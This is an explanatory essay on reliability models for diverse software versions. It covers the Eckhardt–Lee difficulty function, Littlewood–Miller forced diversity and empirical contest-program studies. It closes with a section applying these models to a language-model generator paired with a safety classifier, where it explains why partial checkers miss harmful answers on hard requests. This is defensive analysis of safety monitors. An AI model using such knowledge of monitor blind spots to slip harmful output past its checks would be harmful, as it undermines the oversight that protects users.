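A single version fails on 0.77 per cent of inputs. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on 0.0077², or about 0.0059 per cent, of inputs. The actual rate is about 0.25 per cent, 43 times higher. The second version fails on about 33 per cent (0.0025369/0.0077) of the inputs on which the first fails.

An input has a 1 per cent probability of being hard. If the first version fails on it, that probability rises to 0.0050/0.0077, or 65 per cent. The second version fails on half of the hard inputs, so they account for 32.5 of the 33 percentage points in its probability of failing given that the first version failed.

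Adding a third version would only halve the rate at which all versions fail together, to E[θ³], or about 0.00125. If the versions failed independently, each added version would reduce that rate by a factor of 130.

A fall in the average failure rate of single versions is also a poor guide to how much the joint failure rate falls. Suppose better training made every programmer perfect on easy and moderate inputs. The single-version rate would fall by 35 per cent, but the joint rate by only 1.5 per cent. If training instead halved θ on the hard inputs, to 0.25, the single-version rate would fall by 32 per cent and the joint rate by 74 per cent.

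### When voting beats a single version

A system that fails only if both of its versions fail can never be worse than a single version in this respect, because θ² cannot exceed θ. Majority voting can make things worse. Among N versions, where N is odd, a majority fails on input x with probability

h(θ) = Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. For three versions this is 3θ² − 2θ³. It is smaller than θ when θ is between 0 and 0.5, equal to θ at 0.5, and larger between 0.5 and 1. Voting thus improves the result on inputs that most versions get right and worsens it on inputs that most get wrong.

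Eckhardt and Lee proved that a voting system is at least as reliable, on average, as a single version if θ is never above 0.5. They also proved that this holds when some inputs have θ above 0.5, provided that inputs in any range of θ above 0.5 are no more common than inputs in the mirror-image range below 0.5. For example, inputs with θ between 0.6 and 0.7 must not be more common than inputs with θ between 0.3 and 0.4. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so voting may still help when it does not hold.

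When hardware parts fail independently, majority voting improves reliability as long as the average part fails less than half of the time. That condition is not enough for software. Eckhardt and Lee describe a population of versions that are correct everywhere except on a small set of inputs, where a randomly chosen version fails with probability θ = 0.6. A single version then fails very rarely, but each pair of versions added to the vote makes the system more likely to fail.

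In the three-class example, a voting group of three fails at a rate of about 0.0051, compared with 0.0077 for one version and 0.0025 for a pair that fails only when both versions do. Adding voters can never bring the rate below 0.005, because the vote on a hard input is wrong half the time however many versions take part. If θ on the hard inputs were 0.6, the failure rate would be 0.0087 for a single version, 0.0066 for a group of three and 0.0068 for a group of five. As the group grew, the rate would approach 0.01, which is worse than for a single version. Eckhardt and Lee constructed an example with the same pattern. In another of their examples, seven versions were best, and larger groups did worse but still better than a single version.

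They had no measurements of θ, so they also constructed a distribution that they considered realistic. In it, θ was zero on 98.98 per cent of inputs and at most 0.1 on the rest, and a single version failed on about two in 10,000 inputs. Voting among five versions still reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, but under the independence formula the reduction would have been more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, compared with five under independence.

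### Independence once the input is fixed

The step from θ(x) to θ(x)² assumes conditional independence, which means that for any given input, learning that one version fails does not change the probability that the other does. Eckhardt and Lee obtained this by assuming that the versions are a random sample from the population. They stressed that the independence applies to how the programs are selected, and that failures in use can still be dependent.

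Littlewood and colleagues point out that this is a strong premise, and even advocates of software diversity might regard it as an ideal that real projects cannot reach. Teams that never speak to one another may still communicate indirectly. For example, if one team finds a mistake in the specification, the project manager may send a correction to all of them.

Suppose that θ(x) = 0.1 for some input. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two versions both fail on it with probability 0.01. But suppose the failures occur because, in one project out of ten, the manager sends out a misleading correction and every team follows it. Both versions then fail with probability 0.1. A single version is equally likely to fail in the two cases, so θ is the same, and even someone who knew it exactly could not tell them apart. Without the premise, the formula needs another term:

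P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) + E[c],

where c(x) is the probability that both versions fail on x minus θ(x)². The variance measures the effect of uneven difficulty, and E[c] the effect of shared causes. Nothing prevents c from being negative, for instance if a manager assigns the second team an approach that avoids the first team's mistakes.

Whether an influence belongs to the variance or to E[c] depends on how the population is defined. If every programmer in the population learned from a textbook that contains an error, the error raises θ on certain inputs, but two programmers drawn at random still fail independently on any given input. If the population learned from many textbooks but the two people hired for a project both used the faulty one, the textbook is a shared cause. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, about eighteen of the 48 programs written by coding agents failed on one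 block of inputs. If those 48 programs are the population, θ is about 0.375 on that block, whether the geometry was hard or the models had learned the same mistake from their training data.

### An average over possible pairs

These formulas give averages over the pairs that a development process might produce. A small example from Littlewood and colleagues shows how much individual pairs can differ. It has five possible inputs and four possible programs.

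| Program | Probability of being written | Inputs on which it fails | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | x₂, x₄ | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 0.2 | x₃, x₄ | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.4 | x₃, x₄ | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.3 | x₅ | 0.0005 |

The inputs x₂ to x₅ have frequencies of 0.001, 0.004, 0.0045 and 0.0005. The input x₁ has the remaining frequency of 0.99, and no program fails on it. The mean failure rate is 0.0058. Two independently drawn programs fail together at an average rate of 0.0037, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

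Hardly any pair behaves like this average. With probability 0.42, exactly one of the two programs is program 4, and the two never fail together. With probability 0.36, both are program 2 or 3, which fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second version adds nothing.

Eckhardt and Lee noted that two versions whose failures never overlap, and are therefore negatively dependent, could come by chance from a population in which θ is constant. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, add that the average joint failure rate can be higher than under independence even if most pairs in the population have uncorrelated or negatively correlated failures, because a few pairs with very high joint failure rates can raise the average enough.

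The model therefore helps with decisions made before the programs exist, such as whether to commission a second version. Once two particular programs exist, their joint failure rate depends on where their failures overlap, and a developer has to test them together to estimate it. The model also does not imply that every pair will overlap to the same degree, and the pairs in the Knight–Leveson experiment ranged from complete overlap to none.

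### Measuring θ in real programs

Estimating θ(x) directly means running many versions on x and counting how many fail. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers probably can't do this for a new project, because it takes many independently written programs. For nearly twenty years, the difficulty function remained an abstract explanation of why failures coincide.

Programming contests on the internet eventually supplied enough programs. The University of Valladolid in Spain runs the Online Judge, a website where anyone can submit solutions to published problems for automatic checking. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004), in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, obtained more than six thousand submissions for one very simple problem, which was to calculate a displacement from a whole-number velocity between −100 and 100 and a whole-number time between 0 and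 200. They ran the programs on all 40,401 combinations and grouped the programs that failed on exactly the same combinations.

The programmers' first attempts, 2,529 programs in all, fell into 50 groups. The 1,928 programs in the largest group made no mistakes. For various reasons, 201 programs were wrong on every input. Another 189 were wrong whenever the velocity was negative, because the contest had published two versions of the specification, one asking for a distance, which is never negative, and the other for a displacement. Ninety programs processed only the first line of input, and 27 probably declared a variable incorrectly.

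Bentley and colleagues then calculated θ for each combination of velocity and time. Bishop and Strigini later reported that the values ranged from 0.1012 to 0.2282. θ was higher for negative velocities because the specifications conflicted. It dipped where either the velocity or the time was zero, since a wrong formula can still give the correct answer, zero, there. Apart from these differences, θ was nearly constant.

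| Programs | Mean failure rate | Joint rate, E[θ²] | Joint rate under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 0.186 | 0.0361 | 0.0347 |
| First attempts, without the specification error | 0.161 | 0.0260 | 0.0260 |
| Final attempts | 0.064 | 0.0042 | 0.0041 |
| Final attempts, without the specification error | 0.058 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

Pairs failed together at most 4 per cent more often than independent pairs would. This excess is much smaller than in the Knight–Leveson result, where coincident failures were about ten times as frequent as expected. But a program that fails on every input raises θ equally everywhere, which makes the surface flatter. The 318 first attempts that failed on all or nearly all inputs contributed about 0.126 to θ almost everywhere, two-thirds of its average value.

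No such program would have passed the 200-case acceptance test that Knight and Leveson used. If a similar test had removed all 318, then, ignoring rarer faults, the remaining programs would be the correct ones and the 189 that mishandled negative velocities. For these, θ would be about 0.09 on just under half of the inputs and zero on the others, and pairs would fail together about twice as often as under independence. Bentley and colleagues thus measured near-independence partly because they included programs that nobody would put into use. They cautioned that many of the contestants were probably students or amateurs, and that the task was much simpler than industrial software.

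Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, extended the work to more than sixty contest problems. He calculated how much less often a pair failed than a single version, then removed the least reliable programs from the pool and repeated the calculation. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable programs, a pair failed on average about a hundred times less often than a single version, a much smaller improvement than independence would give.

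The model suggests why programs can become more reliable while the benefit of adding a second one stays the same. Suppose θ is c on a small share f of the inputs and zero elsewhere. A single version then fails at a rate of cf, which falls as f shrinks, but a second version still fails on a proportion c of the first version's failures. If removing bad programs mainly reduces f, the remaining programs fail less often, but adding a second one still lowers the failure rate by a factor of about 1/c. A hundredfold improvement corresponds to a c of about 0.01.

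Van der Meulen also found that a few common faults largely determined the shape of θ. In the "3n+1" problem, the program receives two limits, which may come in either order. Of 13,575 first submissions, 3,585 returned zero whenever the larger limit came first, so θ was at least 0.26 on all such inputs.

The shape of θ changed markedly as programmers corrected their programs, and van der Meulen suggested that debugging may influence it more than the original development does. Measurements of θ on early drafts may therefore be a poor guide to θ for finished products. Van der Meulen used each programmer's first submission that was not completely wrong, partly because the Online Judge does not tell programmers which inputs their programs failed on, so their debugging differs from normal practice. The programs were also short, from tens to hundreds of lines.

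Copying could have undermined the premise of independent draws. Van der Meulen ran programs for several problems through plagiarism-detection software and found a good deal of copying. Most copies came in pairs submitted in quick succession, which suggested one person using two accounts. Nearly all were copies of correct programs, so he expected them to raise the pool's average reliability slightly without changing the distribution of failures.

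Researchers at City University in London and the University of Bristol inserted faults into one program, for instance by replacing "<" with ">", so that they didn't need many programmers. They discarded any altered program that failed on more than 1 per cent of inputs. If the remaining programs are treated as the whole population, all equally likely, pairs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but were still roughly ten to a hundred times more reliable than single programs. However, the faults were mostly slips and included few misunderstandings of the requirements, which tend to affect several people at once.

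### Limits on the joint rate without a full measurement

Bishop and Strigini looked for conclusions that a developer could draw without measuring θ for every input. If θ never exceeds some highest value θ(hi), then θ² is never greater than θ(hi) × θ, and

P(both fail) ≤ θ(hi) × E[θ].

The second version fails on at most a proportion θ(hi) of the first version's failures. In the three-class example, this gives an upper limit of 0.00385, compared with the true rate of about 0.0025. θ(hi) cannot be greater than the probability that a version contains a fault, because a version without faults cannot fail on any input. If one project in ten delivered a faulty program, a second version would, on average, fail on no more than a tenth of the first version's failures.

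This limit holds for any usage distribution, which matters because the same programs may serve different users. If hard inputs in the three-class example made up 1 in 1,000 inputs instead of 1 in 100, and easy inputs replaced them, θ would stay the same for every input. But the second version would fail on about 9 per cent of the first version's failures instead of 33 per cent.

Bishop and Strigini also bounded how far the joint rate can exceed the independence figure when only the ratio k between the highest and lowest values of θ is known. For any usage distribution, the joint rate is at most (k + 1)²/(4k) times the product of the two mean rates. For the displacement problem, k is 2.25, so pairs can fail together at most about 17 per cent more often than under independence.

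In the three-class example, k is 500, so the ratio to independence can be at most about 125. It reaches that limit if about 1 input in 500 is hard and all the others are easy. The joint failure rate is then about 0.0005, a fifth of the rate in the original example, where the ratio was 43. A high ratio therefore does not mean that a pair fails often, and a developer who wants to know how safe a pair is needs the joint rate.

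To estimate k before anyone writes the programs, Bishop and Strigini tentatively suggest assuming that θ is proportional to the amount of program logic needed to handle each input. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, because developers may check complicated parts more carefully. As partial support, they found that the number of faults rose roughly in line with program size in records of 96 different programs for industrial controllers, mostly in the nuclear industry. Those records compare whole programs, so they do not show whether, within one program, inputs that need more logic are more likely to cause failures.

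## The Littlewood–Miller model of different development methods

Eckhardt and Lee modeled every version as a draw from one population of programs, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the others. Engineers often try to avoid this by making the teams work differently. A project might require one team to write in C and another in Pascal, or require the teams to test their programs differently. Airbus used this approach, called forced diversity, in the flight-control software of the A320.

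Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to cover forced diversity. They define a method as the set of constraints that a project places on the development of one version. The probability of producing a given program depends on the method, and a program that is likely under one method may be impossible under another. Each method therefore has its own difficulty function. For method A, θA(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program written using that method fails on input x, and θB(x) is the same probability for method B.

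### From variance to covariance

Suppose a project develops one version by each method, independently. On a fixed input x, both fail with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over the usage distribution gives

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θA(x) θB(x) = E[θAθB].

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Therefore

P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

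If the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance of θ and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's. A variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. A covariance is the average over inputs of

(θA(x) − E[θA]) × (θB(x) − E[θB]).

An input that is harder than average for one method and easier than average for the other contributes a negative term to the covariance. If such inputs outweigh the rest, the covariance is negative, and versions from the two methods fail together less often than independent versions would. The joint failure rate is zero if no input can cause versions from both methods to fail.

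Dividing by E[θA] gives the probability that the second version fails on an input that has defeated the first:

P(B fails | A fails) = E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)/E[θA].

As before, a failure of the first version is evidence about the input, but with two methods it can be evidence that the second version will succeed.

The formula still assumes that the two versions fail independently once the input is fixed, so it leaves out shared causes.

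### The three classes of input with a second method

The earlier invented example had easy, moderate and hard inputs. Suppose a second method, B, does much better than A on the hard inputs and worse on the moderate ones.

| Class | Frequency Q | θA | θB | Joint rate, two A versions | Joint rate, two B versions | Joint rate, one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000009 |
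| Moderate | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.073 | 0.000036 | 0.00048 | 0.00013 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.000004 | 0.0001 |
| All inputs | 1 | 0.0077 | 0.0077 | 0.0025 | 0.00048 | 0.00023 |

Single versions from the two methods fail equally often, on about 0.77 per cent of inputs. A pair with one version from each method fails together on 0.023 per cent of inputs, about one-eleventh as often as two versions from method A. The second version fails on 3 per cent of the inputs that the first fails on, compared with 33 per cent when both come from method A. The mixed pair still fails together about four times as often as independence would predict, because both methods do better on easy inputs than on the other two classes.

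In a second invented example, versions from two different methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Two classes of input are equally common. Method A fails with probability 0.01 on the first and 0.001 on the second, and method B's probabilities are reversed. Each method has a mean failure rate of 0.0055, so independence would give a joint rate of about 0.00003. The actual joint rate is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 on both classes. Two versions from the same method would fail together at a rate of about 0.00005.

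A single version built by a third method, with failure probability 0.004 on every input, would be more reliable than one built by A or B. But two such versions would fail together with probability 0.000016, more often than the mixed pair. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for the British nuclear industry, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) accept that such cases exist in theory but doubt that developers could recognise one in practice.

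### Why mixing methods is the better bet

Littlewood and Miller proved that mixing is the better choice for a developer who is indifferent between the methods. Indifference means having no reason to expect two A versions to fail together more or less often than two B versions, or E[θA²] = E[θB²]. A square is never negative, so on every input

(θA − θB)² ≥ 0, and therefore θAθB ≤ ½(θA² + θB²).

Averaging over inputs gives

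E[θAθB] ≤ ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²]).

Under indifference, the right-hand side equals the joint failure rate of a pair made by either method alone. So a mixed pair is no worse than a pair from one method, and is better unless θA and θB are equal on every input that occurs.

The inequality also holds without indifference. In that case, the mixed pair's rate of failing together is at most the average of the rates for the two same-method pairs, but it may be higher than the rate for two versions built with the better method. If θB on moderate inputs were 0.02 instead of 0.073, two B versions would fail together at a rate of 0.00004 and the mixed pair at 0.00014. A developer who knew this should use method B for both versions.

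For systems that fail only when all their versions fail, the result extends to any number of versions. The best plan is to use each method once if there are as many methods as versions, and to spread the versions as evenly as possible across the methods if there are fewer. Five versions from three methods should therefore follow the pattern AABBC instead of AAABC. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for voting systems in which two of three versions must be right.

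These rules are for developers who lack detailed knowledge of their methods, and such knowledge can reverse them. Suppose a developer knows that θA is 0.01 and θB is 0.001 on a particular input. Two B versions fail together on that input with probability 0.000001, while a mixed pair fails together with probability 0.00001. The rule for five versions also reverses, because a developer who knows which method is best for an input should use it as often as possible.

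### Programs, inputs and pumps

Littlewood and Miller also showed that programs and inputs play symmetrical parts in the model. θ(x) averages over programs for a fixed input. Averaging over inputs for a fixed program π gives that program's failure rate, φ(π). If a randomly chosen program receives two independently chosen inputs, then

P(it fails on both) = (E[φ])² + Var(φ).

A program's failure on one input is evidence that the program is weak, just as one version's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard. In the earlier example with four possible programs, the mean failure rate was 0.0058. Once a program has failed on one input, its chance of failing on another randomly chosen input rises to 0.0080, provided nobody repairs it in between.

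Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applied the model to hardware. Hughes had already published a model much like Eckhardt and Lee's for identical components, such as two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the second is more likely to fail too. Littlewood replaced inputs with operating environments, which include a component's maintenance as well as its physical surroundings. Unlike a conventional program, a component in his model can fail on one occasion and work on another in the same environment. Neither change alters the formula for the joint failure rate.

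Different types of component may have different designs, or they may share a design but come from manufacturers whose tests eliminate different weaknesses. Littlewood illustrated the calculation with invented records of 20 demands on a system with two components of type A and two of type B. He treated each pattern of failures as a separate environment.

| Demands | Failures of the two A components | Failures of the two B components | Estimated θA | Estimated θB | Estimated frequency |
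|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

Littlewood estimated the failure probability of a component type that failed r times in n trials as (r + 1)/(n + 2), which avoids estimates of exactly 0 or 1 when there are few trials. The estimated failure probability is 0.0656 for a pair with one component of each type, compared with 0.0906 for two A components and 0.0756 for two B components. The mixed pair is the least likely to fail, but independence would have given 0.0288. Littlewood acknowledged that sorting environments by their outcomes is unrealistic. Engineers would sort them by physical conditions.

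Hardware engineers can hope to make this calculation with real data because they often have records of many components in a few environments. Software developers instead have a few versions and a vast number of inputs, so Littlewood expected his hardware model to be useful in practice and the software models to remain mostly conceptual.

### Conditions on design decisions

To work out how different two methods are, Littlewood and Miller described each method as a series of decisions, such as which language to use and how to test. They proved that two versions are less likely to fail together when their methods differ on more decisions. Feldt's *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (1998) lists the three conditions that the proof needs for two decisions with two options each.

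- The choice made in one decision must not affect the choice made in the other.
- The decisions must not interact in their effect on failures. If changing the language halves the chance of failing on an input, and changing the testing method also halves it, then changing both must reduce it to a quarter. Feldt gives a plausible case of interaction, in which a tool for finding memory errors helps programmers in C much more than programmers in Java, because Java manages memory automatically.
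- The developer must be indifferent between methods that differ only in which option is chosen, for example between two versions in C and two in Java.

Under the first two conditions, the difficulty function of a method has the form g(x)a(x)b(x), where a depends only on the first decision and b only on the second. Let a₀ and a₁ be the factors for the two options in the first decision, and b₀ and b₁ those for the second. Two versions that differ in both decisions fail together at the rate E[g²a₀a₁b₀b₁]. If they differ only in the first, the rate is E[g²a₀a₁b₀²] or E[g²a₀a₁b₁²], depending on which option they share in the second. Since b₀b₁ ≤ ½(b₀² + b₁²), the rate for versions that differ in both decisions is at most the average of the other two rates, which are equal under indifference. Versions that differ in both decisions therefore fail together no more often than versions that differ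 only in the first.

Feldt tested the theorem on 435 programs that set the brake pressure on a cable as it unrolls to stop a landing aircraft. He produced them by genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly selects the better programs from a pool and recombines their parts. The process involved seven two-way choices, such as whether to test candidates on 36 evenly spaced landings or 25 random ones, and whether programs could contain a subroutine. He produced 15 programs with each of 29 methods and ran every program on 10,000 simulated landings.

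The condition of no interaction held exactly on an average of 74 per cent of the landings on which at least one relevant program failed. This figure includes cases where both sides of the equation were zero, so it probably overstates the support for the condition. The condition of indifference never held. Two programs from the same method failed together on between 3.7 and 6.4 per cent of landings, depending on the method. The theorem predicts that every pair of methods with more differences will do better than every pair with fewer, but this ordering did not hold for any of the decisions tested.

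The averages followed the predicted order. Pairs of programs from one method failed together on 5.09 per cent of landings, pairs that differed in one decision on 4.82 per cent, and pairs that differed in two on 4.76 per cent. Feldt reports that, for all 21 pairs of decisions, programs that differed in one decision failed together less often on average than programs from the same method. The inequality above guarantees this for any set of programs. The prediction that a second difference lowers the rate further could have failed, and it held for 17 of the 21 pairs of decisions.

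The gain was small, and the best method used twice (3.71 per cent) was slightly better than the best pair of methods differing in one decision (3.79 per cent). Feldt stresses that indifference describes what a developer knows. Someone who cannot tell which decisions work best should still mix them, even though the methods will turn out to differ in quality. Developers who learn from several projects which decisions work best would have less reason to mix.

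### Do people who work differently find different inputs hard?

Littlewood and Strigini explain why this is difficult to predict. A difference in method must first change the mistakes people make, then the faults that remain after testing, and finally the inputs on which the programs fail. It can lose its effect at any of these steps. A second difference may add nothing to the first, and it can do harm if it forces a team to use an inferior or unfamiliar tool. They advise separating the teams first, then adding every cheap difference that seems useful and has no obvious drawback. They expect early differences, such as in the requirements or the basic algorithm, to help most, because these usually lead to further differences in the code.

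The Knight–Leveson programs provide a weak test of the model, since students at two universities wrote them. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) examined the 162 pairs that combined one version from Virginia with one from Irvine. The average pair failed together on about 11 inputs in a million, roughly 30 times the rate expected under independence. The covariance was therefore positive, and students at both universities found many of the same inputs hard.

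In 72 of the pairs, at least one version never failed. In another 54, both versions sometimes failed, but never on the same input. The remaining 36 pairs failed together more often than independent versions would.

### A guarantee that does not depend on different failures

Popov and colleagues also examined what forced diversity would achieve if any two faulty versions always failed together. Let qA and qB be the probabilities that methods A and B produce a faulty version, where A is the better method. If the teams develop their versions independently, both versions in a mixed pair, one from each method, are faulty with probability qAqB. Two versions cannot fail together if one is faultless, so the probability that a mixed pair can fail together is at most qAqB.

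If qA = 0.02 and qB = 0.2, this upper limit is 0.0004 for two A versions, 0.004 for a mixed pair and 0.04 for two B versions. A developer who does not know which method is better can therefore avoid the worst outcome by mixing them.

Leaving the teams free to choose offers less protection. If each team chooses method A with probability α, the limit becomes (αqA + (1 − α)qB)². At even odds this is 0.0121, three times the limit for a mixed pair. Free choice gives a lower limit than mixing only if

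α > 1/(1 + √k), where k = qA/qB.

In this example k is 0.1, so teams would have to choose the better method more than 76 per cent of the time. This threshold gets closer to 100 per cent as the inferior method gets worse.

The same reasoning works for any required failure rate, because a pair is never less reliable than its better member. For instance, qA and qB can be the probabilities that a version fails more than once in 10,000 inputs, instead of the probabilities that it contains a fault. This makes forced diversity a robust choice for a developer who is uncertain which method is better. A developer with strong evidence that A is better has a harder decision, because using A twice lowers the limit but gives up the chance that different methods will lead to different failures. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that predicts which effect will be larger.

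They illustrated the calculation with 246 solutions to a mathematical problem, after excluding programs that failed on more than 1 per cent of inputs. Of the 217 programs in C, 45 were faulty, compared with 3 of the 29 in Pascal.

| | Any two programs | One C and one Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs faulty | 3.87% | 2.15% |
| Both fail on at least one common input | 2.32% | 1.62% |
| Share of faulty pairs with a common failure | 60% | 76% |

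Requiring the two programs in a pair to be in different languages reduced the proportion of pairs that could fail together, but only because every pair then included a program in the more reliable language. When both programs were faulty, mixed-language pairs were more likely to share a failure than pairs chosen without regard to language. Only three Pascal programs were faulty, so this is weak evidence about the two languages. Still, forced diversity helped here even though the data did not support the premise that different methods fail on different inputs.

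### Image classifiers with different architectures

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, applied the Littlewood–Miller model to neural networks. They tested networks that classify photographs on clean images and on images corrupted by patterns such as lines, water drops or a chequerboard. They mainly compared convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining small local patterns, with transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

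They first compared twelve single networks on clean images and on images with lines drawn across them. Four of the results show the pattern.

| Network | Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, images with lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 25.6 | 75.9% | 35.0% |
| ResNext101 | Convolutional | 83.4 | 82.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin tiny | Transformer | 28.3 | 81.3% | 55.3% |
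| DeiT-base | Transformer | 87.3 | 83.3% | 64.1% |

A small transformer handled the lines better than a convolutional network three times its size, and Rosales and colleagues concluded that architecture mattered more than size or accuracy on clean images. But all twelve networks did worse on the spoiled images. If clean and spoiled images count as two environments in Littlewood's sense, the difference between them adds a positive amount to the covariance for every pair of networks. The total could be negative only if, within each environment, the images that were hard for one network differed enough from those that were hard for the other.

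Rosales and colleagues then formed all 364 possible groups of three from fourteen networks. Many groups did better than their best member when averaging the members' scores, but most did worse when using majority voting.

They also measured each group's diversity in two ways. The first was disagreement, the share of images on which one network is right and another is wrong. Groups with more disagreement gained less from grouping, probably in part because a weak member disagrees often. The second was how much the members differed in the pixels that influenced their answers. This measure rose with the gain on clean images, but on spoiled images the members' average accuracy predicted the gain better than either measure of diversity.

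Attempts to create diversity within a single architecture had little success. Groups made from eleven variants of ResNet50 with different depths and widths improved on their best member by less than 0.04 per cent. Training three copies of ResNet50 together and penalising them for similar predictions did not make the group more resistant to corruption, but a training objective that balanced the group's accuracy against each member's helped on three of the four kinds of corruption. Training the networks to rely on different pixels was unstable, and the best attempt reached 63.7 per cent accuracy on clean images, compared with 78.2 per cent for a group of three different architectures trained separately.

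The Littlewood–Miller model allows for negatively correlated failures when two methods have different difficulty functions, but does not guarantee them. In the three-class example above, the two functions differ and the covariance is positive. Rosales and colleagues therefore overstate the model when they summarise it as predicting negative correlation whenever the functions differ. They also did not estimate difficulty functions or joint failure rates, so their experiment tested whether differences between networks make a group more accurate, but not whether those networks fail on different images.

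By 2026, researchers were also testing forced diversity in programs written by language models. Nogueira and colleagues' voting results suggest that changing the model changed which problems and tests were hard, but not enough to make failures independent. Changing the programming language made little difference in their experiment or in one by Ron and colleagues.

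## From two versions to a generator and its checker

The models described so far compare components that attempt the same task, such as two launch programs that should give the same answer from the same radar echoes, or two image classifiers that label the same photograph. A generator and its checker do different tasks. If a user asks a language model about a toxin, the model writes an answer and the classifier decides whether to release it. The checker's misses matter only when the generator has failed, because otherwise there is nothing harmful to release.

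Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, call this arrangement asymmetric and N-version programming symmetric. Software engineers disputed the value of N-version programming for years, but most of them treat checkers as obviously good practice. Popov and Strigini think this is because engineers believe checkers are simple. Verifying a result often takes less code than computing it, so a checker is easier to write and to get right. Its specification may also differ so much from the program's that nobody expects the same mistake in both. Wasserman and Blum, who proposed new ways of building checkers in 1997, expected few correlated errors for this reason. Popov and Strigini point out that engineers once found it just as reasonable to expect separately written versions to fail independently.

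*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990) compared voting on the launch task with self-checks, which are tests inside a program that raise an alarm when its data look wrong. Each of 24 programmers wrote some checks from the specification alone, then read an existing program and added more. The checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions had not revealed in a million random inputs, apparently because a check can examine a program's internal state, whereas a vote compares only final results. However, some programmers wrote much better checks than others. Some checks missed errors because they were in the wrong place, and many raised false alarms. The classifiers that read the internal activations of GPT-5.6 have the same potential advantage over a checker that reads only the finished answer.

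A checker can miss an error without being faulty. Popov and Strigini describe a program that should calculate the sine of x to within 5 per cent. A simple checker might raise an alarm if the result is greater than 1 or clearly greater than x. If x is 1.1, the correct result is about 0.89, but a result of 0.5 passes both tests. Popov and Strigini call this a partial checker, because its specification doesn't cover every error. A checker that applied the inverse of a reversible function to the program's result and compared the outcome with the original input would be complete, and could miss an error only through a fault of its own. Nobody can write a complete checker for harmful text, so safety classifiers are partial. A classifier that looks only for biological threats will pass harmful answers on other subjects, however accurate it is.

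### The miss rate that counts

Let h(x) be the probability that the generator gives a harmful answer to input x, and m(x) the probability that the checker passes a harmful answer to x. Like the difficulty function θ, both are averages over everything random, including the words the generator samples and, if the developer has not yet built the stack, the generators and checkers that the same process could produce.

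Suppose for now that the two components fail independently once the input is fixed. The checker is then just as likely to miss the generator's harmful answer as any other harmful answer to the same request. Harm gets out on input x with probability h(x)m(x). Averaging over the usage distribution gives

harm released = E[hm] = E[h] E[m] + Cov(h, m).

This is the Littlewood–Miller formula with h and m in place of the two methods' difficulty functions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the same equation for software that one language model writes and another tests. Dividing by E[h] gives the checker's miss rate on the generator's failures:

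E[hm] / E[h] = E[m] + Cov(h, m) / E[h].

This is the miss rate that counts. It equals the average miss rate E[m] only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose that h takes the values of θ from the earlier example with three classes of input, and that the checker's miss probabilities are 0.01 on easy inputs, 0.05 on moderate ones and 0.4 on hard ones.

| Class | Frequency Q | h | m | Harmful answers per million requests | Harmful answers released |
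|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 900 | 9 |
| Moderate | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1,800 | 90 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| All inputs | 1 | 0.0077 | 0.0175 | 7,700 | 2,099 |

The checker passes 2,099 of the generator's 7,700 harmful answers, or 27 per cent, because 65 per cent of those answers are to hard requests. The checker's average miss rate is 1.75 per cent, so a developer who multiplied it by the generator's failure rate would expect 135 harmful answers to reach users.

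A developer who compares checkers by average miss rate can also choose the wrong one. A checker that missed 3 per cent of harmful answers in every class would look worse on a test that followed the usage distribution, but it would release 231 harmful answers per million requests, about a ninth as many as the checker that looked better.

The covariance could be negative if the generator tended to fail on requests whose harmful answers are easy to recognise. Ghanem shows that it cannot be negative if both probabilities depend on a common difficulty and neither ever falls as that difficulty rises. Whether requests that are hard to refuse safely also produce answers that are hard to classify is an empirical question, which the difference between the two tasks does not settle.

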